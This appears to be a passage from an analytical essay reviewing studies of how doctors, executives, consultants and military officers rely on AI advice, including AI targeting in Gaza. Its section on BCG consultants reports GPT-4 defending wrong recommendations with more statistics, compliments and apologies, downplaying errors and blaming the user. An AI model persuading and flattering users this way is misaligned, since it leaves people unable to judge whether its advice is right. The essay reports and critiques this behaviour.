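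The other trial tested the effect of bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically. In the summer of 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

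| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups received good advice. If the errors did no harm in those three, the reasoning score must have fallen by about 28 points in the other three cases. It must have fallen even more for doctors who consulted the model, because some of their colleagues never looked at it.

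Like the mammogram experiment, the trial is limited because no group worked without advice and errors were far more frequent than a doctor would see with a good current model.

Doctors in the trial were still swayed by wrong advice after 20 hours of training. This does not show that training is useless, because, as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have done worse, or even better if the course mainly encouraged people to use the model. The results of the two Pakistani trials are consistent with training that makes doctors rely more on the model without making them much better at judging when to rely on it, but only a trial that randomly assigns the training could establish this.

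Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases that give the doctor every relevant fact at the start. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* studied a setting closer to practice, in which an AI made suggestions while doctors were still questioning a simulated patient. It too reported a sign of over-reliance.

### Alerts in Nairobi

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, had more success in real consultations by giving clinicians advice without waiting for them to ask. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that Penda first built reminders based on decision trees into its electronic records, but fixed rules could not cover the variety of patients its clinicians saw. It then tried an early language-model assistant, which improved some care, but the company still wanted a way to step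 in at important moments without wearing clinicians out with alerts.

The next version, AI Consult, used an OpenAI model to check the patient's record at key points as the clinician filled it in. A green mark meant the model had found no problem, and a yellow mark meant there was advice the clinician could read or skip. A red mark meant there was a possible safety problem and opened a message the clinician had to look at before going on. The clinician still made the decision and could leave everything as it was.

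At first, more than a third of visits ended with a red warning unresolved. Penda then had colleagues who liked the tool show others how to use it, and gave clinicians feedback on how they were responding to it. The share of visits that ended in red fell to about a fifth, with no similar fall among clinicians who did not see the alerts. Clinicians who saw the alerts also began to trigger fewer red warnings in the first place, so they may have been learning from the tool rather than losing skill as the Polish endoscopists may have done.

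Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of records from almost 40,000 visits at 15 clinics judged that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The lower error rates suggest that acting on the tool's warnings did more good than harm overall, although a clinician who cleared a warning was not necessarily right to act on it, since the warning could have been mistaken.

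The effect may be smaller than it appears. The reviewers worked from written records, and AI Consult also prompted clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI staff also co-wrote the study. Even so, the study is better evidence about everyday reliance than any of the written-case trials, and it shows that the same doctors may respond quite differently to the same tool once their employer works to get them to use it. Zara had some success with a similar approach when it changed the information its franchise managers saw about their own results.

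Doctors in another field trial showed no sign of copying from a model. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot prepared material for specialists before they saw a patient. The researchers tested whether a classifier could distinguish the notes of specialists who had received this material from the notes of those who had not, and it did little better than guessing. They take this as strong evidence that the specialists did not simply adopt the model's text. We would also expect this result if the specialists had paid little attention to the material, as the admissions officers may have done with their scores.

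### How much should a doctor defer to a much better adviser?

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the gap between AI and unaided doctors has grown. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study of MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates language models to diagnose cases. The study was published in *Science* that October. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time. Doctors were right 36% of the time with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency department cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and doctors 47%.

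The test also required more than the earlier ones did. In *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, the doctor or AI starts with a short summary and has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. A language model responds to the questions and test orders, giving real results when the published case contains them and making up realistic ones when it does not.

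Suppose a doctor and MAI-DxO disagree about one of the very hard cases, and one of them is right. We can work out how likely it is to be the AI. Write x for the share of all cases in which the doctor is right and the AI is wrong. Since the AI is right in 47% more of the cases overall (83 − 36), the share in which it is right and the doctor is wrong must be x + 0.47. So

**chance that the AI is right, given that exactly one of them is = (x + 0.47) / (2x + 0.47)**

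The AI is wrong in only 17% of cases, so the cases in which the doctor is right and the AI is wrong make up at most 17% of the total. Even at that maximum, the AI is right in 79% of the disagreements in which one of them is right. If the doctor and the AI make errors independently, the doctor is right and the AI is wrong in about 6% of cases (0.36 × 0.17), and the AI is right in 90% of these disagreements. For the emergency cases, the same assumption gives 82%.

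A doctor with no other information should therefore side with the AI almost every time. If the doctor's and the AI's errors were independent, a doctor who overrode the AI only when it was wrong and they were right would be correct in about 89% of the hard cases, 6 percentage points more than by always copying it. Few people could choose their overrides that well, and a doctor who chose them badly could easily lose more than 6 points.

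In practice, a doctor would usually have other information to consider. The comparison was with individual general physicians, and a specialist team treating its own kind of patient would deserve more weight. A doctor at the bedside may also notice things that aren't in the file. Doctors don't always have to accept or reject a diagnosis immediately, because they can often order a test that would settle it. This is a sensible way to rely on advice about a disease the doctor has never seen, provided the test is safe and there is time for it.

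It is unknown whether doctors would defer to this extent. The closest evidence is the Pakistani trial of trained doctors, in which the model alone scored about 40 points higher than unaided doctors. The trained doctors who used the model closed most of that gap, but more than a quarter of it remained. However, the trial graded written reasoning, and its published averages do not show which advice the doctors rejected.

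Fear of blame could make doctors either more or less likely to follow a model's recommendations. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be legally liable for following a wrong recommendation or rejecting a right one, because it is not yet legally settled whether using AI is part of normal care. A recommendation to release seems to have lowered bail judges' risk of blame for being lenient, but doctors can't yet count on the same protection.

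The doctors in the *Science* study did not see MAI-DxO's answers, so the study measured the gap in accuracy between them and the system, not how they would respond to its advice. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital. According to EconoTimes, it will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. That would test whether the gap persists outside a simulation, but not how often doctors would take the system's advice.

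## Executives and consultants advised by chatbots

In several experiments, talking with a chatbot changed the answers of experienced business people, sometimes for the worse. This happened even though executives and consultants tend to be very confident in their own judgment, which normally makes people discount advice. An executive deciding which brand to invest in usually can't test a chatbot's advice, as a doctor often can with a diagnosis, and may wait years to learn whether the choice was right.

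### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Harvard Business Review, 2025), Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders asked more than 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Some participants then consulted ChatGPT, others discussed the question with peers, and everyone forecast again. Those who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts and became more confident, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs and became more cautious. The ChatGPT group's final forecasts were less accurate than the peer group's.

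Few experiments compare an AI with human advisers so directly among senior people, but this one covers a single share over one period. When 300 people forecast the same share, the result is closer to one test of ChatGPT's optimism than to 300 tests. Suppose the executives first forecast $130 on average, and advice moves them to $135. If the price turns out to be $120, the advice has increased their error from $10 to $15, but if the price turns out to be $140, it has cut their error from $10 to $5.

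The experiment also can't show that executives give a chatbot more weight than a colleague, because the two groups heard different advice. The label experiments avoided this problem by giving everyone the same number. The peers had just made their own forecasts, so a discussion let people pool several estimates, which tends to reduce error regardless of who made them. ChatGPT has also gone through several generations since the experiment.

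The rise in confidence is the more worrying result, because it doesn't depend on what Nvidia's shares did next and executives are already overconfident. In a survey by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), finance chiefs gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the stock market's return. The actual return fell inside the range only 36% of the time, according to *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024). The same paper describes a similar test of GPT-4, using the price histories of individual shares in about 10,000 cases. GPT-4's ranges were much better calibrated than the finance chiefs', but its average forecast was a return of 2.2% in the next month. That would compound to about 30% a year, far more than shares have historically earned. Asking such a model for a range might have made an executive more cautious, but asking only where the price was heading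 would probably have produced an optimistic answer with reasons to support it.

### A case that GPT-4 got wrong

Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested GPT-4 on business problems in 2023 with 758 consultants from the Boston Consulting Group. They first measured how well each consultant worked without AI, then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts.

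One set of tasks, which suited the model, involved inventing a product and planning its launch. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). Consultants who started in the weaker half improved by 31%, and those who started in the stronger half improved by 11%.

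The researchers designed the other task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Consultants had to choose a brand strategy using a spreadsheet and interview notes. GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed a crucial point in the notes. Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5% reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the overview.

If the consultants with GPT-4 would otherwise have done as well as the group without it, the model misled at least 16% of those who would have been right (13.9/84.5). In the group with the overview, the share was at least 29%. The true shares are higher if GPT-4 also helped some consultants who would have been wrong. As with the trained doctors in Pakistan, a little instruction in using the tool didn't protect people from its errors, and here it may have made things worse.

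A current model would probably solve the 2023 case, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about chatbots today, but people will likely still find it hard to know when to rely on one. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the limit of the model's abilities a "jagged frontier", because two tasks that look equally hard to a person may fall on opposite sides of it. The consultants had no obvious sign that the brand case was beyond the model's abilities. The experiment didn't include advice from a human expert, so it can't show whether they would have followed a colleague's mistaken analysis just as readily.

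### Challenging the model

A consultant who suspects a mistake can ask the chatbot to justify its answer. Randazzo and colleagues, in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, studied 72 BCG consultants who tried to check GPT-4's work in this way. They had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an article from MIT's business school, reports that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

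When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics and arguments for it. When they persisted, it added apologies, compliments and assurances of effort, but did not change its conclusion. Its tactics became more varied after further questions. Some replies admitted an error but presented it as minor, and one suggested that the consultant had failed to supply the financial data. Others used "we", as if the consultant and the model were partners.

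A chatbot that stands by a correct answer is doing what a good human adviser should do. The problem arises if it defends a wrong answer just as vigorously, because questioning it then doesn't help the person tell whether it is right. Downes (2026) doubts that the case had a single correct answer, and points out that a business student might also defend an analysis against a professor. Downes also objects that the researchers studied the 2023 version of GPT-4, which is a good reason not to assume that current models respond the same way.

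The study is better evidence of what GPT-4 wrote than of how it affected the consultants. Randazzo believes that users in this position are either persuaded or worn down until they accept the answer. To test that, researchers would have to randomize the replies, so that some consultants received a vigorous defence and others a plain admission of doubt. GPT-4 defended its answers more strongly when consultants challenged them harder, but that may be because the weakest answers attracted the most questions.

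The researchers' practical advice is sounder. They recommend checking a chatbot's claims outside the conversation, which in the brand case would mean going back to the spreadsheet and the interview notes. They also suggest having a separate AI system criticise the first one's answers. This should help when the two systems make different mistakes, but much less when both overlook the same sentence in an interview.

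### Reasons, agreement and effort

People might defer more to a chatbot than to a score alone because it gives fluent reasons, because it agrees with them, or because accepting its answer saves effort. Experiments so far have not separated these explanations, although each would produce different results.

A chatbot can offer a dozen arguments for its answer, whereas the national security professionals in the experiment by Logg and colleagues saw only a number. Olejnik, summarising research on political persuasion, reports that the density of information in an AI's messages explained 44% of their persuasive impact. Persuasion fell when researchers told the AI to avoid factual claims, while tailoring messages to the individual made little difference. Political attitudes differ greatly from investment decisions, but the finding fits the replies that the BCG consultants got when they first pushed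 back. Calibrated reliance depends on whether the reader can check the reasons. Radiologists diagnosed more accurately when GPT-4 gave step-by-step reasoning, perhaps because they could compare it with the image. An executive given 15 statistics about an unfamiliar market may be unable to check any of them.

Agreement with the user is harder to detect, because weight on advice is undefined when the advice matches what the person already thought. If an executive tells a chatbot that an acquisition looks promising, asks for its opinion and hears the same view, the executive's answer doesn't change. Any harm would come from greater confidence and a lost chance of correction.

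The Nvidia result offers a rough test of this explanation. If ChatGPT had only echoed each executive's forecast, confidence would have risen but the forecasts would have stayed about the same. The forecasts rose, so agreement can't fully explain the result unless the executives' questions were more optimistic than their forecasts. In the consulting study, GPT-4 often sounded as if it agreed with consultants, telling them "You are correct in your assessment", but kept to its own conclusion. Such flattery may make people more willing to accept a view they had doubted, which differs from confirming what they already believe.

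People who want to save effort might copy the AI's answer if they trust it, as Dell'Acqua assumed in modelling recruiters, or ignore it if they trust their own judgment. The 72 consultants who kept questioning GPT-4 were clearly not saving effort, but some of those who got the brand case wrong may have relied on the model's summary instead of reading the notes carefully.

Advice can also create more work than a person can manage. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) studied financial analysts who had an AI tool from the data company FactSet. The tool gave them more information, but the signals in their reports were less consistent with one another, and less consistent reports tended to have less accurate earnings forecasts. The paper attributes the loss of accuracy to overload, since someone still has to check the extra evidence and reduce it to one number. If so, AI can make a professional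 less accurate, even one who doesn't defer to it.

### An adviser that sometimes declines to answer

An AI could reduce that work by giving advice less often. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond to an AI that sometimes abstains, or withholds its advice. They analysed the choices of 455 online participants who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each question had two equally good options and two or three clearly worse ones. Participants made a choice, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. They never learned whether they had been right.

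For half of the participants, roughly, the AI advised on every decision. For the rest, it displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions, chosen at random. These participants had read that it would advise when its input was judged to be helpful. On the last two decisions, the AI always recommended a good option that differed from the participant's first choice, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to it:

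| | AI that always advised | AI that sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The "experts" were the roughly 25% of participants who rated their own financial skills most highly. They accepted recommendations from the AI that always advised about half as often as the other participants did. Some of those refusals did no harm, because a participant who had already chosen one good option gained nothing by switching to the other. Abstention made the self-rated experts more willing to accept advice. Acceptance fell among everyone else, but by little enough to be due to chance.

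The timing suggests that abstention preserved the experts' willingness to listen rather than increasing it. Among experts whose first answer was wrong, about 60% in both groups accepted advice early on. Acceptance later fell to 41% with the AI that always advised, and was 67% with the one that sometimes abstained. These percentages come from only 182 decisions, so they are imprecise. The advice was sound throughout, so the decline can't be a reaction to seeing the algorithm make mistakes, as it was in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues.

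Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to lower mental effort. Experts with the abstaining AI rated the burden of dealing with its advice at 2.1 out of 5, while experts with the other AI rated it at 2.6. Everyone else rated it at 2.8 with either AI. But the researchers estimate that the lighter burden accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the roughly 15-point increase in experts' acceptance. They also report that abstention had almost no effect apart from the burden, but their calculation assumes that any such effect was the same for experts and everyone else, and the two groups had responded to abstention in opposite ways. Lower effort is therefore likely part of the explanation, but probably not most of it.

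Another possibility is that the AI that always advised was more annoying. On the two decisions where the other AI abstained, the always-advising AI recommended a good option whatever the participant had picked, so it advised some people to replace one good answer with another. The researchers found no sign that experts who met more disagreement became less receptive, though they had few experts to test this on.

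Neither greater trust nor greater skill seems to explain the result. Abstention did not clearly increase the experts' confidence in the AI's recommendations, so this is another case in which reliance changed without a matching change in trust. Participants' opinion of their own skill predicted how they responded to abstention, but their actual accuracy did not.

That last finding is the most relevant to executives, who may consider themselves experts in many subjects, but the participants were online workers rather than senior professionals. A real system would also withhold advice for a reason, such as low confidence, so users could learn something from its silence, and the advice it did give should be better. Penda Health's tool in Nairobi worked a little like this, interrupting clinicians only when it detected a possible safety problem.

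### Does seniority make a difference?

There is little direct evidence on how reliance on language models varies with seniority, and most of it is self-reported. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), senior software engineers reported favoring language models over documentation or discussion with peers less often than junior and mid-career engineers did. Mid-career engineers reported the most use of models in place of talking to co-workers or attending meetings, while junior and senior engineers reported similar, lower levels. Engineers at every level said they were cautious about adopting a model's output without review.

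*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) asked office workers to imagine doing tasks with AI and to say whether they would still ask colleagues for help. Managers were more inclined to ask, scoring about half a point higher than junior staff and 0.4 points higher than senior non-managers. But the sample included only about 20 managers, or 8% of participants. The paper suggests the difference may come from the kind of work people do, since junior staff have more routine tasks that AI can finish without a colleague's help.

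Usage records avoid the problems of self-reports, but they measure how often people use a chatbot, not how much they rely on its advice. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) compares the number of ChatGPT messages that people at different levels of the same firm send each week. An executive who sends one message and acts on the answer relies on the model more than an analyst who sends 50 and rejects every reply.

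Executives may also rely on a chatbot without using one themselves. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes a chain in which an analyst writes an assessment, an AI system summarises it, a manager turns the summary into a briefing and an executive approves the recommendation. Suppose the analyst wrote that a new factory would pay for itself only if a supplier held its prices for two years. The AI system might shorten the condition to "if costs remain stable", and the manager might write only that the factory should pay for itself. Nobody has made an obvious mistake, but the executive approves the plan without knowing that it depends on the supplier's prices.

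Hill calls this loss of caveats "qualification attrition". Shortening a document doesn't have to cause it, since a one-page summary can keep a crucial condition that a hundred-page report would bury. Chains of human advisers lose caveats too, and Hill offers a theory but doesn't measure how much AI adds to the problem. AI does make it faster and cheaper to produce summaries that look complete, so more of what reaches an executive may have passed through a model. In all the experiments on aversion and appreciation, researchers tell people that their advice comes from an algorithm. An executive reading a briefing may not know that, and so has no particular reason to be more or less suspicious of the advice than of a colleague's.

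## National security professionals and military officers

In experiments, national security professionals have mostly stuck with their own judgment when they received advice from software. Press reports from the wars in Gaza and Iran describe nearly the opposite, with officers approving targets from AI systems very quickly. Both could be accurate because the conditions were so different.

### Discounting every adviser

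Logg and colleagues tested whether expertise changes how people respond to an algorithm. They recruited 70 American national security professionals, mostly government employees and contractors, and 301 online workers. Everyone made four estimates, and estimated again after seeing advice on each one. They first guessed the weight of the man in the photograph from the earlier experiment. They then forecast the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016, that a North American country, the European Union or an EU member state would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage by the end of 2016, and that Britain would formally start leaving the European Union before July 2017. The advice on these three events came from a public forecasting tournament. Some participants read that it came from an algorithm, and others that it was the forecasters'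 average.

The online workers again gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals moved only a little towards the advice under either label, less than the 30% or so of the way that people usually move. The two groups were about equally accurate when the advice was labelled as human, but the professionals were less accurate than the online workers when it was labelled as an algorithm's.

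Accuracy here means the Brier score, which measures the error in a probability. If p is the forecast probability and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't,

**Brier score = (p − y)² + ((1 − p) − (1 − y))²**

A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 2, and answering 50% to every question would score 0.5. The advice on Tesla was a 20% probability. Tesla delivered 76,230 cars, so the event did not happen, and the advice scored (0.2 − 0)² + (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

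By that standard, some of the advice was poor. The tournament gave a 54% chance that Britain would give notice of its departure, which it did in March 2017, so that advice scored 0.42. The tournament gave the sanctions a 12% chance, and they came on 29 December, two days before the deadline, for a score of 1.55. The three scores average 0.68, so someone who adopted every piece of advice would have done worse than someone who always answered 50%. If the sanctions had come a week later, the advice on them would have scored 0.03 and the average would have been 0.18. Three events are far too few to show how much accuracy professionals lose by ignoring a good adviser, so the small weight they gave to the advice is sounder evidence than their accuracy.

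The professionals gave little weight to advice from either algorithms or people, which is evidence that they discounted advice in general rather than especially disliking algorithms. But only 61 of them completed all four tasks, so the experiment could have missed a modest preference for either source. The gap in expertise was also smaller than it sounds. On a scale of how often they made forecasts at work, from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day), the professionals averaged 3.7 and the online workers 2.3. The professionals were also older, and all but three were men. Still, Logg and colleagues cite an earlier study with a similar result, in which experienced attorneys gave less weight to advice about a verdict than law students did.

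### Friend or foe in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, identified aircraft under time pressure. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and judged whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They practised on five pictures with feedback, then judged ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and either ten or seven seconds for each.

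After most answers, participants received a recommendation and could change their answers. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. Each recommendation was randomly right or wrong.

The estimated chance that people changed their answer after hearing from the AI was 20% among those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with some, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Participants also switched about 3 to 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Those rounds hid more of the aircraft and were also harder in other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time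 pressure.

Switching is not the same as automation bias, because the advice was designed to be right half the time. That is no better than chance, but participants had no way of knowing this. On the five practice pictures, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, when guessing would have averaged 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing has no strong reason to keep an answer or to change it.

In May 2025, the same experiment went to cadets at West Point, the academy that trains many of the US Army's officers. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, compared 236 cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The main results were:

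| | West Point cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after the experimental treatment | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| – when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| – when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| – when the adviser was an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| – when the adviser was a human | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (easier rounds) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
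| Rejected right AI advice (easier rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

(The paper's summary statistics put the overall switching rates higher, at 14% and 23%, but the cadets' rate is about 60% of the civilians' on either measure.)

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, and whether the adviser was human made little difference. Neither factor affected civilians of the same age. The cadets' response is encouraging because people need this kind of information about past testing to calibrate their reliance on an adviser, although the descriptions were fictional and the advisers described as well tested were no more accurate than the others.

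Cadets also followed wrong AI advice less often. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8% of the time and civilians 18%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The 3.9% and 9.0% in the table are shares of all the easier rounds counted, including those in which the AI was right.

The high rates of rejecting right advice are less trustworthy. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so we would expect about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind. The published percentages are based on 516. For civilians, the expected number is 1,560 and the published one is 1,592. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant, and in many of those, "rejecting"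 right advice would just mean keeping a right answer. Kahn and colleagues also note that the measure doesn't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

The researchers suggest that the cadets' training, which includes courses on AI and on decisions in combat, may explain why wrong advice misled them less. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. They got 77% right on their own, compared with 52% for the civilians, so they had more reason to stick to their answers. Wrong advice still misled the cadets less after an adjustment for practice scores, but those scores were based on only five pictures and are a rough measure of skill. The civilians also came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

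General attitudes to AI do not explain why the civilians changed their answers much more often than the cadets. The two groups' average trust scores were almost the same, at 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for civilians on a scale from 0 to 1. Cadets were more excited about AI but also more worried about its dangers, and they were less likely to think it was more accurate than people.

Being able to see the aircraft may also have mattered. The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments in which AI inputs made no detectable difference to battlefield decisions, apparently because participants were confident in what they could perceive directly. An officer at headquarters deciding about a building hundreds of miles away cannot see it directly and may have only the system's data to go on.

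### What senior officers say they would trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers who were further into their careers than cadets. They were at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate people the military may later promote to general or admiral, and most were between 36 and 55. The October 2023 survey used a conjoint experiment, a method for finding out which features of a complicated thing people care about.

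Each officer read nine descriptions of a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI technology against an equally strong opponent. Every description combined nine features at random, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control humans kept, how many civilians died and who regulated it. The officer then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Since the features varied independently, the effect of any one of them is simply a difference between two averages:

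**effect of a feature = average trust when it is present − average trust when the baseline is present**

For example, average trust was 0.70 when the AI had the highest level of precision and 0.59 when it had the lowest, so the effect of precision was 0.11, or a little under half a point on the original five-point scale.

Civilian deaths affected trust the most. The highest level of deaths reduced it by 0.31 compared with the lowest, or about one and a quarter points on a five-point scale. Full autonomy reduced trust by 0.09 compared with a system that shared control with people, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with none. A large contribution to winning the war raised trust by only 0.05. Whether China or Russia also had the technology made no clear difference, which is a little surprising because fear of falling behind a rival is a common argument for adopting military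 AI quickly.

Officers who thought Congress should approve the military's use of AI trusted the technology more, though the statistical evidence for this is weak. Lushenko suggests that political approval may protect commanders from blame when something goes wrong, much as a recommendation to release a defendant may have protected bail judges in Kentucky.

The experiment measured officers' stated trust in AI, not their reliance on it, since none of them received advice from an AI or made a decision. They also rated their trust after learning how many civilians had died, whereas an officer deciding whether to follow a recommendation does not yet know the outcome. A low rating for an AI whose use killed hundreds of people may reflect disapproval of the result more than doubt about the system's advice.

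The findings don't clearly extend to strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis, although Lushenko presents them as evidence about such decisions. The officers rated a technology that might fly, drive or orbit, and might carry out strikes or relay messages. Advice to a president about whether an enemy is bluffing has no precision rating, and nobody can say in advance how many people will die if the president follows it. Lushenko argues that the same considerations probably apply at every level of war, but recommends that later surveys ask about strategic decisions explicitly. The survey also could not reproduce the lack of sleep and anxiety of a real crisis.

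Some officers' comments suggest that they would not fully trust AI even if it performed better. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but accepted that AI would be a big part of the future. A person with that attitude can still follow an AI's recommendation when no better source is available.

### Approving strikes in a simulation

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross came closer to studying a real military decision. They reconstructed the interface and functions of an AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

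*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The gap disappeared when participants saw more detailed information. A reader's comment under Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes the extra detail as three points of source data for each strike.

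This is aversion by the comparison standard, which the experiments with American professionals and cadets did not find. One possible reason is the stakes. Misjudging an aircraft in a survey or making a bad forecast about Tesla has no consequences, but these participants had to imagine killing people. Their aversion was strongest when more civilians were at risk, which fits Lushenko's finding about civilian deaths. Alternatively, participants may have assumed that a human officer had already checked the information, whereas the system's information might not have been checked by anyone. If so, they were responding to a difference in how closely the target had been checked, and the extra detail closed the gap by letting them do some checking themselves.

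Shereshevsky says the study found no evidence of automation bias, contrary to legal scholars' common assumption that officers will approve whatever the machine recommends. The comparison with human officers only partly supports this. In a hypothetical case where participants approved 80% of strikes based on human intelligence and 70% of those based on the system, they would be averse to the system by comparison but might still be approving many strikes they should have refused. Closing the gap between the two approval rates doesn't prove that the extra detail improved participants' judgment either, since detail can persuade people without helping them spot a mistake. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

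### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Press accounts of the war in Gaza describe Israeli officers who readily relied on an algorithm. The military used an AI system called Lavender to score how likely individual Palestinians were to belong to a militant group. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, intelligence officers said that they spent about 20 seconds approving a strike, and that many of them checked only that the target was a man, although they knew that Lavender was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

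The Israeli military disputes this account. According to The Washington Times (2024), it said that such systems were only tools for analysts, who had orders to verify independently that each target was lawful. The NZ Herald describes a process for tunnels, rockets and other military sites in which an intelligence analyst vets the software's recommendations and a senior officer adds those that pass to a bank of targets. The checks on individual people may have been different. Kahn and colleagues think that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. They interpret a later Washington Post investigation as showing that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israel's commanders had chosen to accept.

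That last point would change the diagnosis even if the reports of 20-second approvals are accurate. An officer who believes a wrong recommendation because a computer produced it shows automation bias in the usual sense, but one who knows that one recommendation in ten is wrong, and approves them anyway because the commander has accepted that rate, may not overtrust the system at all. The outcome for the person targeted is the same, but training officers to be more sceptical would help only with the first problem, and the second would require the commander to change the rule. The Washington Times quotes earlier reporting by +972 Magazine that, early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check thoroughly why the system had chosen someone.

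The survey also did not reproduce the wartime workload, since its participants had no queue of targets and no commander waiting for their decisions. A passage from *Black Box Warfare*, quoted in the comments under Schneier's post, states that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign. Reviewing them all at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, so ten officers could finish in two or three days. At an hour each, the same officers would need about a year of ten-hour days. A commander who wants to strike most of the targets quickly has to accept short reviews or find far more reviewers.

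Shereshevsky makes a related argument about scale, based on theory rather than experiments. People working without AI might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system might find 50 in a day. The laws of war permit armies to attack lawful targets but don't require them to, and in the past armies left many alone partly because they couldn't find and strike them all. Aversion among individual officers would do little to offset the increase in targets. If officers approved 90% of the targets that people found but only half of those that the system found, they would approve 90 strikes a year without AI and more than 9,000 with it.

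Survey participants may also behave more carefully because they know researchers are watching, or because they have no reason to hurry and have not just approved 50 similar strikes. Anger could matter too. A comment on Schneier's post lists vengefulness towards the adversary among the traits associated with approving more strikes in the study, and that feeling may be stronger in the first weeks of a war than when answering a questionnaire. Nobody has measured how much each of these differences contributes. Researchers could test the effect of a queue fairly easily by giving officers the same simulated targets with different amounts of time.

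### Maven and the school in Minab

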